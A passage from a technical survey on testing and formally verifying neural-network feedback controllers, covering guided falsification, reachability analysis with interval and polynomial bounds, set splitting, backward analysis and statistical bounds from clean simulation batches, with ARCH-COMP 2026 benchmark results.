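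On easy requirements, guidance makes little difference because random sampling finds a violation before guidance begins. Ψ-TaLiRo samples 100 points before its model chooses any. With free signals, it found a violation of AT2 in all ten trials, after a mean of 9.7 simulations. The ten trials took only 97 simulations together, so every violation was found among the first 100 points of its trial.

AT1 is hard because only inputs very close to the extremes break it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show that full throttle at the first three of the seven control points, followed by none, gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which is only 0.2 over the limit, so a uniform draw has almost no chance of exceeding it.

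Random corners would do much better. Only the first four throttle values and first two brake values matter in the first 20 seconds, and a corner with all six right produces the same violation as full throttle throughout. At least one corner in 64 therefore works, and 191 random corners would have a 95 per cent chance of including one. The competition's baseline draws uniformly from the whole range, so a tool that beats it on AT1 might still not beat a batch that includes corners.

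### The F-16 and the neural-network controllers

Most of the competition's problems vary inputs over time, but the F-16 problem varies only the starting state, so it is the closest match to the search for a dangerous start. The roll angle can start between 36 and 51 degrees, the pitch between −72 and −63, and the yaw between −67.5 and −22.5. The aircraft must not hit the ground within 15 seconds.

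The competition has no random baseline for this problem. Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, says that the free-signal baseline did not cover it, and the 2026 results contain only four entries. All four tools found a crash in every trial, taking 46 to 389 simulations on average. Part-X, which divides the inputs into regions, found none in ten trials.

FReaK, which took part in 2025 but not in 2026, needed one simulation on average. It fits a surrogate whose motion is linear in transformed coordinates, then computes the surrogate's reachable sets. Its success is consistent with ATheNA's hint that the highest roll and lowest pitch are the most dangerous. Three angles have only eight combinations of highest and lowest values, so an engineer could try them all before setting up a guided search.

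The F-16's controller is conventional. Only two of the competition's problems, the magnet and a steam condenser, have neural-network controllers. On the magnet, whether guidance helps depends on the input format. With free signals, random search found a violation of the settling requirement in all ten trials, after 38.6 simulations on average. ForeSee needed 72.9, ATheNA 198.3 and Ψ-TaLiRo 366.9. With the prescribed format, random search needed 277.2, and all the guided tools with results needed fewer, averaging from 52.9 to 158.2.

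Several different search methods can miss the same violation. The steam condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds. No tool with a result in 2026 found a violation of this requirement, but in 2025 Khandait reported that FReaK found one in all ten trials with free signals, after 45.1 simulations on average.

### When guidance fails

A guided search relies on the robustness value falling as the search approaches a counterexample. The controller with a spike in the middle of the initial set violates this assumption. Outside the spike, the robustness value falls steadily towards the upper end of the set. A search that follows this slope ends at the starting state 1, where the value is 0.7, unless it lands on the spike. Sensitivity-guided search from 0.9 also ends there. The slope does not affect uniform draws.

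When small changes to the input leave a requirement's value unchanged, the optimiser has no direction to follow and is in effect searching at random until it tries a change large enough to alter the value. This often happens with requirements about gears, because the selected gear is a whole number and a small change in the throttle may not change it.

Signals on different scales can hide the useful part of the value. A run breaks AT6a only if the engine speed stays below 3,000 and the car still reaches 35 in the first 4 seconds, so the robustness value is the larger of two numbers:

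max(highest engine speed − 3,000, 35 − highest car speed)

Suppose the engine peaks at 3,400 in two runs, while the car peaks at 30 in one and 50 in the other. Both runs get a value of 400, although the second already has the car speed that a violation needs. The value gives the optimiser no information about car speed until the engine speed is close to 3,000. Dividing each signal by its typical range helps balance the two numbers, but the value still depends only on the larger one.

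ForeSee avoids the comparison by working on one part of the formula at a time, which it chooses by tree search. In the prescribed format, it needed 108.2 simulations on AT6a, compared with 156.6 for random search, 269.9 for ARIsTEO and 304.5 for Ψ-TaLiRo. On a similar requirement with a speed limit of 50 over 8 seconds, ARIsTEO succeeded in only four trials, while random search succeeded in all ten. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures are partly due to its setup, which searches for violations of all ten transmission requirements at once with a shared budget of 1,500 simulations.

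A search can miss a violation even when its guidance is accurate. ATheNA's hint for AT1, to keep the throttle high and the brake low, is correct, yet ATheNA found no violation in ten trials. Its annealing method changes the inputs at random, so it can come close to maximum throttle and minimum brake without reaching them. Coming close is not enough when the violation exceeds the limit by only 0.2. A search that also tries the exact extremes avoids this problem.

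The competition's simulation counts also leave out the work of tuning. ATheNA's developers had to decide how much weight to give each of their hints. FlexiFal's developers used trial and error to find the smallest initial dataset that still led to a violation. Someone testing a new controller does not know whether a violation exists, so they cannot tune a tool this way. Khandait and colleagues, who do not name a winner, warn that tuning for each experiment can be very time-consuming.

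### Using rough sets to choose where to simulate

Reachability analysis can guide a search even when it is too imprecise for a full proof. Any part of the problem that it proves safe needs no simulations, so more of them can be run on the rest.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this to controllers made of ordinary code. Its neural network models the plant, not the controller. The code takes one of k branches at every control step, so there are k^H sequences of branches over H steps, or more than a million with four branches and ten steps.

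RampoNN first computes the range of control values that each branch can produce. It then works through a tree of branch sequences, starting with the shortest. For each one, it encloses all the states that could follow and computes a lower and an upper bound on their robustness values:

- If the lower bound is above zero, every continuation is safe, and RampoNN drops that whole part of the tree.
- If the upper bound is below zero, it marks the sequence as unsafe.
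- If zero lies between the bounds, it extends the sequence by one step and tries again.

S-TaLiRo then searches only the full-length sequences that remain uncertain. An example with three branches and three steps has 27 full-length sequences. Proving branch 0 safe at the first step removes nine of them, and proving two of the three continuations of branch 1 safe removes six more. Together, the three proofs remove 15 of the 27 sequences from the search.

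The bounds must be reasonably tight for this to work. Tsujio and colleagues therefore use networks built from Bernstein polynomials, whose range is easy to bound. For a water tank, the computed sets were 88 to 171 per cent larger than the region that ten million random samples covered. With standard ReLU networks they were between 324 and 21,927 per cent larger. On an engine model with a larger network, even the Bernstein sets were about 20 times the sampled size. (The text gives an excess of 19 per cent, but the volumes in the results table imply 1,901 per cent.)

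Tsujio and colleagues gave each method three hours and increased the number of steps from 2 to 10. S-TaLiRo on its own ran out of time without finding any of the violations deep in the tree. The ReLU version also timed out and left almost every sequence uncertain. RampoNN found the most violations, with a reported speed-up as high as 98.27 per cent, which presumably means it cut the time to about one fifty-eighth.

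They also used RampoNN to repair an engine controller. It found a violation in the first version in 40 seconds and another in the corrected version in just over a minute. On the third version it ran for 17 minutes and found none. Its proofs that parts of the tree are safe hold only if the assumed limit on the plant network's error is correct. Where it had to rely on S-TaLiRo, finding no violation does not prove safety.

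The same idea works with a learned controller if one divides the initial set into cells instead of following branches. For the controller with the spike, the crude method of adding up ranges gives next states between −0.6 and 0.9 for all starts from 0 to 0.6. That proves 60 per cent of the initial set safe in a single step. All the counterexamples are in the other 40 per cent, so sampling only there reduces the number of uniform runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one from about 240 to 95. The misleading slope does not matter, because the set computation does not follow it.

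### Dividing the budget

After a clean random batch, guided search is worth its time only if it is likely enough to find what the batch missed. Let g be the chance that it does, and let d be the time it takes. By the same reasoning as in the break-even rule, it saves time on average if

d < g(R − v)

where R is the time for reachability analysis and v the time to confirm a violation. Suppose g is 2 per cent, and ignore v. With CORA's 2023 times, guided search is then worth up to 7 seconds on the quadrotor, slightly more than the 5 seconds for the random batch. On cruise control it is worth less than a tenth of a second, so one should go straight to reachability analysis. If a proof would also take an hour of someone's time, the limit rises to more than a minute on both problems.

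This suggests the following division:

1. **Random runs and corners come first.** They need no tuning, and their robustness values provide starting points for the guided search.
2. **Guided search gets about as many simulations as the random batch**, if the formula allows it. It should start from the few runs with the lowest values and include exact extremes among its proposals. With equal shares, the total is at most about twice what the better method would have needed alone.
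3. **The guided search ends early if its values stop falling while still well above zero**, or if they are flat from the beginning. More uniform runs are then a better use of the remaining simulations.
4. **A rough reachability analysis comes next**, followed by simulations only in the cells that it leaves unproved. The rest of the time goes to analysing those cells more precisely.

Guided search should get a larger share of the runs when a problem has many time-varying inputs, because uniform draws rarely combine many extreme values. If only a few starting values are uncertain, a smaller share is enough, since corners and splitting already cover the problem well. The log should record guided runs separately from the uniform batch, because guided runs are not independent draws.

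## Proving the remaining starting states safe

When neither random runs nor a guided search finds a violation, the starting states that nobody simulated may still be unsafe. Reachability analysis tries to prove them all safe at once. It uses the same operations as validated simulation but begins with the whole initial set instead of a tiny box, and most of its difficulty comes from that extra width.

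### One control period

Because the controller holds its output between readings, the analysis works through one control period at a time:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the system can be in when the controller takes a reading.
2. Compute a set that contains every output the network can give for those states.
3. Compute sets that contain every state the plant can pass through before the next reading, given those outputs.
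4. Compare these sets with the unsafe region.
5. Take the set for the end of the period as the new starting set, and return to step 2.

Many controllers also convert their inputs and outputs, and the analysis must enclose the results of those conversions. In the docking problem that Wang and colleagues analysed, the network receives the spacecraft's position divided by 1,000, and a tanh function maps each output to a value between −1 and 1.

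Cruise control takes 50 rounds of this procedure. The competition's CartPole problem, in which a cart balances a pole, takes 500, because its controller reads the state every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. Each round starts from the previous round's over-approximation, so errors accumulate.

### Bounding the network's output

Zonotopes keep some of the relations between quantities that plain interval arithmetic loses. They represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the original two-neuron example, the starting states from 0 to 0.9 are x = 0.45 + 0.45a, where a is the shared unknown. Then 1.5x is 0.675 + 0.675a and −x is −0.45 − 0.45a, so their sum is 0.225 + 0.225a. This gives the exact range, 0 to 0.45, whereas adding the separate ranges gives −0.9 to 1.35.

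A ReLU unit that is on for some states in the set and off for others needs an approximation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a method that traps such a unit between two straight lines. If its input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number r, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve.

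For starts from 0 to 1, the input of the example's second unit, x − 0.95, ranges from −0.95 to 0.05. The upper line is then 0.05x, which becomes x when multiplied by the weight of 20. With α = 0, the lower line is zero. The next state therefore lies between 0.5x and 1.5x, and so between 0 and 1.5. Zonotopes give slightly looser bounds here because they normally use two parallel lines.

| Starting states | True next states | Plain intervals | Zonotope | Linear bounds |
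|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.45 | −0.9 to 1.35 | 0 to 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 2.5 | −0.95 to 1.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

With a limit of 1.2, zonotopes and linear bounds both prove the starting states in the first row safe, while plain intervals leave them undecided. No sound method can prove all the starting states in the second row safe, because some of them lead to violations of the limit.

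In a deeper network, the method of Li and colleagues works backwards from the output. To bound the output from above, it replaces each unit with its upper line where the unit's weight is positive and with its lower line where the weight is negative. The resulting bound is a linear function of the network's input. The calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can do it for tens of thousands of cells at once.

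### How the computed set grows

A tight bound on the network's output isn't enough if the tool passes only the range of outputs to the plant analysis. That analysis must then cover every combination of state and output, including ones that never occur, such as a high state with the output meant for a low one.

The small example shows how badly this affects the analysis when the starting states range from 0 to 0.3 and we follow the loop for four control periods with plain intervals.

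| After period | True states | Computed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 | −0.3 to 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.075 | −0.9 to 0.675 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.0375 | −2.03 to 1.01 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.019 | −4.05 to 2.77 |

Without control, this plant multiplies its state by 1.5. The controller stabilises it by subtracting x, so the true states halve every period. An analysis that does not track how u depends on x misses this stabilising effect, and its computed set roughly doubles in width every period. By the fourth period, it can no longer prove that the state stays below 1.2, although the true state is almost zero.

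Taylor models avoid this by expressing the state and the control in the same variables, usually the starting state, so that 1.5x and −x combine into 0.5x. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products of the unknowns. They can therefore represent the curved sets that the plant produces, whereas a straight-edged set would have to include extra states.

A 2023 comparison suggests how much it matters to track the control's dependence on the state. Wang and colleagues combined the network verifier α,β-CROWN with Flow*, a tool for analysing plants, and passed only ranges between them. The combination decided 2 of 29 test cases, while their own POLAR-Express, which passes Taylor models through the network, decided all 29. CROWN-Reach now preserves the dependence by symbolically joining linear bounds of the same family to Flow*'s Taylor models. In 2026 it proved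 the competition's attitude-control problem in 3.2 seconds. The 2023 combination ran for almost ten minutes on an attitude-control problem and failed to decide it, though the hardware and much of the software have changed since.

Another source of growth is the wrapping effect, caused by enclosing a turned or stretched set in an upright box. If the plant turns a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. Eight such turns return the true square to its starting position, but boxing the result after every turn makes the sides 16 times too long. POLAR-Express reduces the effect inside the network by combining the linear maps of successive layers before enclosing the result in a box. Computing time then grows quadratically with the number of layers instead of linearly.

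A controller that reads the state more often usually performs better, but these errors make it harder to verify because the analysis needs more rounds to cover the same time. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) report that in earlier work on steering a taxiing aircraft, raising the control frequency reduced the area that could be verified as safe. The area shrank because of the limits of the analysis, not because the steering got worse.

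### Splitting the initial set

A smaller set produces less error, so the usual response to an undecided result is to cut the initial set into cells and analyse each one. The next table shows this with plain intervals for the two-neuron example, starting with the whole initial set, 0 to 1. Each step cuts the undecided cell in half, and the table gives the computed next states for the two halves.

| Cut at | Cell below the cut | Cell above the cut |
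|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.75, safe | −0.25 to 2, undecided |
| 0.75 | 0 to 0.625, safe | 0.125 to 1.75, undecided |
| 0.875 | 0.25 to 0.563, safe | 0.313 to 1.625, undecided |
| 0.9375 | 0.375 to 0.531, safe | 0.406 to 1.563, undecided |
| 0.96875 | 0.438 to 0.891, safe | 0.828 to 1.531, undecided |
| 0.984375 | 0.844 to 1.195, safe | 1.164 to 1.516, undecided |
| 0.9921875 | 1.172 to 1.348, undecided | 1.332 to 1.508, unsafe |

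After seven cuts, the analysis has proved every start from 0 to 0.984375 safe and every start from 0.9921875 to 1 unsafe. The interval between them, less than 0.8 per cent of the initial set, is undecided. It contains the true boundary, about 0.9854, so it has safe starts at one end and counterexamples at the other. More cuts narrow the interval but can never remove it, because some cell always contains the boundary.

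Better bounds avoid most of this work. Linear bounds prove the whole range from 0 to 0.984375 safe in one computation, because the upper line is exact at the end of the range. Tools have to balance precise analysis of a few cells against quick analysis of many. On the "less robust" double pendulum, JuliaReach used 72 cells and CROWN-Reach used 225, yet CROWN-Reach finished about 12 times faster. On the cart attached to a spring, with the ReLU network, CROWN-Reach needed 12 cells and JuliaReach 240.

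The undecided part is harder to shrink in more dimensions. In one dimension, the boundary between safe and unsafe starts is a point, and one cell contains it. In four dimensions, it is a three-dimensional surface. If each side of the box is divided into 128 cells, a flat boundary parallel to one of the faces passes through about 2.1 million of them. Those cells make up less than 1 per cent of the volume, but the tool has to analyse them all to reach that precision.

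The choice of dimension to cut also matters. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule based on the linear bound, which multiplies the size of each variable's coefficient by the cell's width in that dimension and cuts the dimension with the largest product. Suppose the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 − 4x₁ − 0.2x₂, and the cell is 0.1 wide in x₁ and 1 wide in x₂. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the rule cuts x₁, although the cell is wider in x₂. This rule doesn't always give a better result than halving the longest side, because the bound is only an approximation.

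The width of a starting range alone can be a poor guide to how finely to split it. In the unicycle problem, JuliaReach's developers split the car's heading into seven parts and its x-coordinate into three, even though the heading's range is only 0.01 wide and the x-coordinate's is 0.05. A small error in heading grows into a large error in position as the car drives, and the whole car must end up inside a small target.

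### A violating run inside a cell

Suppose that after the first cut, someone simulates a start of 0.99. The next state is 1.295, so the cell from 0.5 to 1 contains a counterexample. But about 97 per cent of the cell is safe. Discarding it all would halve the range of permitted starts to remove an unsafe strip that covers about 1.5 per cent of that range.

The remaining starting states can be kept only if they are proved safe. Runs from 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all pass, but they leave the states between those points untested, just as runs from the full initial set do. The tool has to keep dividing the set into smaller cells until it has proved the cells around the violation safe.

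If the engineer only needs to know whether the controller meets the requirement from every permitted starting state, the analysis can stop at the first confirmed counterexample. If the engineer wants to know where the controller may safely start, the analysis should continue and sort the cells into safe, wholly unsafe and undecided.

It helps to mark the undecided cells in which a run has confirmed a violation. More precision cannot prove the whole of such a cell safe, so the tool should split it at once or leave it undecided. A more precise analysis may still prove an undecided cell safe if it has no known violation. α,β-CROWN looks for counterexamples before it starts splitting and again inside the cells as it splits them. Li and colleagues note that a counterexample may be easier to find once the search is confined to a small cell.

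### Comparing runs with the computed set

Runs that find no violation are still useful at this stage. Apart from numerical error, every simulated state is one the system can reach, so the runs give an inner estimate of the reachable set. The over-approximation must contain this estimate, and the gap between them is an upper bound on how much unnecessary width the analysis has added.

For starts from 0 to 0.9 in the small example, simulated runs from the two ends give next states of 0 and 0.45. The interval computation gives a range of −0.9 to 1.35, which is five times as wide. The highest simulated state is 0.75 below the limit of 1.2, so a proof needs an upper bound that exceeds that state by no more than 0.75. The current bound exceeds it by 0.9, so reducing this error by a sixth would be just enough for a proof.

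Making this comparison at every control period shows where the analysis goes wrong. If the computed set stays close to the runs for 30 periods and then widens suddenly, the cause is probably specific to that period, such as a group of ReLU units that switch within the set. Steady growth from the beginning points to lost dependence or wrapping. A wide gap can also mean that the runs have missed extreme states, so it is worth adding runs from the corners before concluding that the analysis is at fault.

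Sometimes the runs show that there is little slack. In the unicycle problem, simulated cars reach the target only just in time, so JuliaReach's developers evaluated the Taylor model at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the whole last time interval. This gave a smaller set that fitted inside the target.

If a simulated run leaves the computed set and numerical error cannot explain it, either the tool is unsound or the simulator and the tool are using different models. Wang and colleagues discovered the fault in CORA's quadrotor sets this way. On another of their problems, both CORA's simulated runs and its computed sets differed from those of the other tools. Checking CORA's sets only against its own runs might not have revealed that error, so it is better to take the runs from separate software.

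### Using runs to decide where to split

Runs can also tell a tool which cells are worth cutting. An early method of this kind comes from Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*. It splits the set of inputs to the network, not the initial set of the closed loop, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on many inputs and draw a box around the outputs.
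2. Use interval arithmetic to bound the outputs for the whole input set.
3. If a cell's output bounds lie inside the box from step 1, keep the cell as it is.
4. Otherwise, cut the cell in half and bound the outputs of both halves.
5. Stop when the cells reach a chosen minimum width, and combine the bounds of all the cells.

The final answer is a range for each output, and it must be at least as large as the box because it has to include every simulated output. A cell whose bounds fit inside the box can't widen that range, so step 3 saves work by not analysing it further. In the two-neuron network, the true control outputs run from −0.95 to 0. If the runs have reached both ends, the cells from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75 need no further cuts, because their bounds are −0.5 to 0 and −0.75 to −0.5. All the remaining cuts fall between 0.75 and 1, where the second unit switches on.

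Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the position of a robotic arm from its two joint angles. After simulating 1,000 inputs, the method needed 397 cells and 0.14 seconds to compute the network's output range. Their earlier method, which divided the input set evenly, needed 16,384 cells and 4.43 seconds to compute the same range.

The runs cannot make the result unsound, since every bound still comes from interval arithmetic. With too few runs, the box is too small and the tool makes unnecessary cuts. An implementation must keep the bounds of every cell, including the one at which it stops. The published pseudocode appears to drop that last cell, which would make the result unsound.

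For a closed loop, the method alternates between bounding the network in this way and enclosing the plant's motion with CORA. Xiang and colleagues used it to prove a version of cruise control safe for 5 seconds, with the lead car starting between 94 and 96. The current competition problem allows any starting position between 90 and 110. The method finds a tight range for the control input, but it passes that range to the plant analysis without keeping track of how the input depends on the state. More cuts cannot restore this dependence, because they split only the network's inputs, and the plant analysis still starts from the whole set of states.

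ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use simulated runs to guess a region, then check it with a reachable-set computation. They want to replace the network with a simple linear model, but the model is valid only within a limited region, and they don't know in advance how far the system will travel. They simulate the system from random starting states in a cell, draw a region around the start and end points, and enlarge it a little. They then fit the linear model, add its error as a disturbance and compute the reachable set. If the set leaves the region, they enlarge the region and try again. A bad guess takes more time but doesn't invalidate the proof, provided the error bound holds throughout the region.

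### Working from both ends

The computed set is usually widest in the last few control periods, and a proof often fails there. FABRIC (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*) avoids some of these periods by working backwards from a target, which is either the goal or the unsafe region. It splits the time limit into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target, and checks whether the two computed sets fit together.

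With disturbances, a target has two backward sets. The may-set contains every state from which some permitted disturbance leads to the target, and the must-set contains only the states from which every permitted disturbance does. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, FABRIC over-approximates the region's may-set and checks that the forward set does not intersect this over-approximation. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it under-approximates the goal's must-set and checks that the forward set lies inside this under-approximation.

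In the two-neuron example, every state above 0.9854 breaks the limit of 1.2 one step later. Suppose a backward analysis shows that all dangerous states lie above 0.98. If the forward set at the step before the last stays below 0.98, the system is safe at the last step too, and the tool doesn't have to propagate the forward set through the steep part of the controller.

Sampling helps find the inner set needed for a goal. The CRISP variant draws evenly spread points from an over-approximation of the backward set and keeps those whose computed next states all lie in the target. It finds a large box among the kept points, then runs forward reachability analysis on the entire box. It accepts the box only if this analysis proves that every state in it leads to the target. An earlier tool, BURNS, samples from the whole operating range. On the six-dimensional attitude-control problem, BURNS found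 no usable box even with up to 50 million samples, while CRISP found one after about an hour and a half.

Refinement also improves the may-set. The first backward computation allows the system to be anywhere in its operating range, which makes the bounds loose. FABRIC uses the result as a new, smaller range and repeats the computation. On attitude control, this made the computed set about 200 times smaller.

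Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with the forward method on its own. The table gives their times in seconds for the largest controller in each problem.

| Problem | Forward only, goal and safety together | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

On the unicycle, each FABRIC proof was more than seven times as fast as the forward analysis. But one forward run proves both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate backward computation for each. Proving both took 2,928 seconds with forward analysis and 793 seconds with FABRIC, a speed-up of 3.7. On attitude control, FABRIC was faster for safety alone but took about twice as long as forward analysis for both properties. On the cart, FABRIC was slower for either property.

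The unicycle analysis used only 3 backward steps out of 50. Backward steps take longer than forward ones, and Akinwande and colleagues leave the best way to divide the steps between the two for future work, so someone with a new problem would have to find it by trial and error. The speed-up is also measured against a slow forward method. JuliaReach proved the competition's unicycle problem in 7 seconds, though with a different network and continuous motion. FABRIC's results are evidence that backward analysis can shorten a long proof, but weaker evidence that it is the fastest way to verify these systems.

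### What "unknown" meant in the 2026 competition

An "unknown" result can come from a false requirement, an over-approximation that is too loose, or a budget that ran out. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach returned "unknown" on the quadrotor and CORA on the "less robust" double pendulum. Other tools proved both requirements, so the analysis was too loose in these cases. No tool refuted a requirement that another had left undecided. This is partly a selection effect, because tools that simulate first have already refuted the false requirements that have easy counterexamples before they start the analysis.

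On the quadrotor, CORA completed its proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and split the initial set into 1,024 cells, dividing each position into eight parts and one of the velocities into two. JuliaReach's proof is correct but covers only a box one hundredth as wide as the initial set in each of six dimensions, or one trillionth of its volume. Covering the whole set with boxes of that size, at 10 seconds each, would take about 300,000 years on one processor, so splitting alone is not a practical way to extend the proof to the full problem.

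No tool proved CartPole or spacecraft docking for the full initial set. On CartPole, Sasaki and colleagues suspect the frequent control steps, which can make the over-approximation looser. In docking, the spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer to its target:

speed limit = 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its computed set explodes, and after 95 seconds it returned "unknown". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, the only one in the competition with a curved boundary. The curve may make the final check harder, but it does not explain the explosion, because the equations and the controller determine how the set grows.

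The starting values suggest a further reason. Both coordinates can be as low as 70, which puts the spacecraft at a distance of about 99, where the speed limit is 0.403. Each velocity component can be as high as 0.28, for a total speed of 0.396, so the worst permitted start is only 0.007 below the limit. An error of 0.1 in each thrust component over one control period of one second would change the speed by up to 0.012. Unless the controller brakes quickly from such a start, a small over-approximation is enough to prevent a proof.

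Successful proofs of docking fit this explanation. JuliaReach proved the requirement in about 7 seconds after its developers halved the range of both velocity components. That change raised the smallest starting margin from 0.007 to 0.205. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used a smaller network, starting positions between 24 and 26, and fixed values for both velocity components. The smallest starting margin was about 0.075. Three tools proved the requirement in 33 to 46 seconds, but three others returned "unknown".

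The navigation problem shows how much the controller itself can matter. Standard reinforcement learning produced one of the robot's two controllers. The other, which has the same number of neurons, was trained by treating each state as a small set and adjusting the weights to suit the whole set.

CORA verified the robustly trained controller in 2.3 seconds but needed 412 seconds and recursive splitting for the standard one. CROWN-Reach used 25 cells for the robustly trained controller and 640 for the standard one, and JuliaReach verified only the robustly trained controller. Both controllers meet the requirement, so testing with random starts would probably have shown little difference between them. Robust training made the network's response easier to enclose, which reduced verification time by a factor of 181 with CORA and 6 with CROWN-Reach.

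### What to change after an "unknown"

The first step is to compare the computed set with the runs, because different kinds of error need different remedies. If the set grows too fast within each period, shorter time steps or higher-order polynomials may help. If it grows because the initial set is wide, it is more promising to split the initial set, starting with the variables that most affect the result. JuliaReach needed both remedies on the double pendulum. If the computed set loses the dependence between state and control, splitting the initial set further may reduce the error only slowly, and a tool that keeps the dependence is a better choice.

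Trying another tool is worthwhile even when it is unclear why the first one failed, because no tool in the 2026 competition was best on every problem. CORA was about a hundred times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but could not prove the double-pendulum requirement that CROWN-Reach proved. The second tool must use the same model as the first, including the way the controller holds its output between readings.

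If the analysis remains too loose, the engineer can retrain the controller with sets, as in the navigation problem. The earlier runs don't apply to the new controller, so the whole procedure has to start again. Retraining is easier to justify early in development than after months of testing.

The last option is to prove less, by shortening the time limit, relaxing the requirement or shrinking the initial set. Shrinking the set evenly around its centre is simple but wasteful. Suppose a four-dimensional controller fails only when every variable starts in the top tenth of its range. Cutting a tenth from both ends of every range removes the failures but keeps only 41 per cent of the volume. Cutting the top tenth from just one range removes them too and keeps 90 per cent. Sorting the cells of the full set can show which cut to make.

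Anyone who shrinks the initial set should say so next to the verdict, because the loss is easy to overlook. On CartPole, CORA's developers reduced every range to 40 per cent of its original width and proved the requirement in 227 seconds. Because there are four variables, this leaves 2.56 per cent of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues state the reduction in the text, but the results table lists the problem as verified, with an asterisk. JuliaReach's docking proof covers a quarter of the initial set's volume, and the corresponding table lists it as "unknown". Someone who read only the tables would think the first result was a success and the second a failure, although both proofs cover only part of the initial set.

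A clear report gives the original ranges, the proved ranges and the share of the original volume they cover, and it lists the rest as undecided. It should also explain how the system will be kept from starting outside the proved ranges, since the proof does not cover those states.

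## What a clean batch of runs does and does not show

When no tool can prove a requirement for the whole initial set, as happened with spacecraft docking in 2026, a clean batch of runs may be the only evidence about most of the starting states. It cannot prove that those states are safe, but under certain conditions it puts an upper limit on the hit probability, the chance that a randomly drawn starting state is a counterexample.

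### The zero-failure bound

N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, where p is the hit probability, so a clean batch is evidence against a large p. For 95 per cent confidence, the bound is the value of p at which a clean batch has exactly a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

This is the run-count formula solved for p instead of N. For large N it is close to 3/N.

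| Clean runs | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 36.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |

The bound depends only on the number of runs, whatever the network or the number of state variables. But when there are many dimensions, a region with a small share of the volume can still be wide. A cube that fills 0.3 per cent of the initial set spans 23 per cent of each variable's range in four dimensions and 38 per cent in six.

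The 95 per cent means that if a controller's hit probability is above the bound, fewer than one batch in twenty will come out clean. It is not the probability that a controller with a clean batch is below the bound, which also depends on how many of the controllers tested are above it. Suppose 95 controllers out of 100 have a hit probability of 0.3 per cent, just above the bound for 1,000 runs, and the other five never fail. About five of the 95 will have a clean batch of 1,000 runs, as will all five that never fail, so nearly half of the controllers with a clean batch will be above the bound.

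The bound can also be correct for an unsafe controller. In the original two-neuron example, 1.46 per cent of starts fail, and a clean batch of 100 runs gives a correct upper bound of 2.95 per cent.

### How the conditions fail in practice

The calculation assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, a number of runs fixed in advance and a correct check of each run.

Guided runs and corner runs are not independent draws, so they don't count towards N. Reusing a random seed is a less obvious mistake. If ten machines each simulate 100 runs from the same seed, they test the same 100 starts ten times, and the bound is 3 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

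The bound describes a share of the initial set only if the sampling distribution is known as well as fixed. CORA's default sampling method has an undefined distribution, so a clean batch from it bounds the hit probability under that method but not the share of the volume that fails. Leaving out crashed runs also changes the distribution. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs crash and the other 980 pass. If we count the crashes as possible violations, the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the bound to batches with failures, gives an upper limit of about 2.9 per cent.

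Fixing the number of runs prevents people from starting again after a bad result. With a hit probability of 0.3 per cent, someone who simulates 20 batches of 1,000 runs has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one clean batch to report. Stopping early is harmless if the count includes every run since the first and none has failed. After 400 such runs, the bound for 400 holds, whatever the original plan was. The bound is wrong only if the series stays clean until the bound falls below the true hit probability, and the chance of that is less than 5 per cent.

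An imperfect check weakens the bound. If the check has an 80 per cent chance of detecting each violation, 1,000 clean runs support a bound of about 0.37 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. If it can never detect a kind of violation, such as one that falls between samples, no number of clean runs can bound how often that kind occurs.

The formula does not apply if an engineer retrains a controller to pass the same starts used to test it, because those starts are no longer random with respect to the controller. Suppose an engineer tests the two-neuron controller from 1,000 random starts, finds about 15 violations and retrains until all 1,000 starts pass. In the worst case, retraining corrects the controller only within 0.0001 of each failed start. These repairs cover at most 0.3 per cent of the initial set, so nearly 1.2 per cent still fails. For the repeated test, the formula would give a limit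 of 0.3 per cent, about a quarter of the true figure.

Drawing fresh starts after each round of training restores independence, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If ten successive controllers each have a hit probability of 0.3 per cent, the chance that at least one passes a fresh batch of 1,000 is about 40 per cent. To allow for ten attempts, an engineer can divide the 5 per cent error among them, giving each 0.5 per cent. The bound after N clean runs is then about 5.3/N, so it takes about 1,760 clean runs to bring it down to 0.3 per cent.

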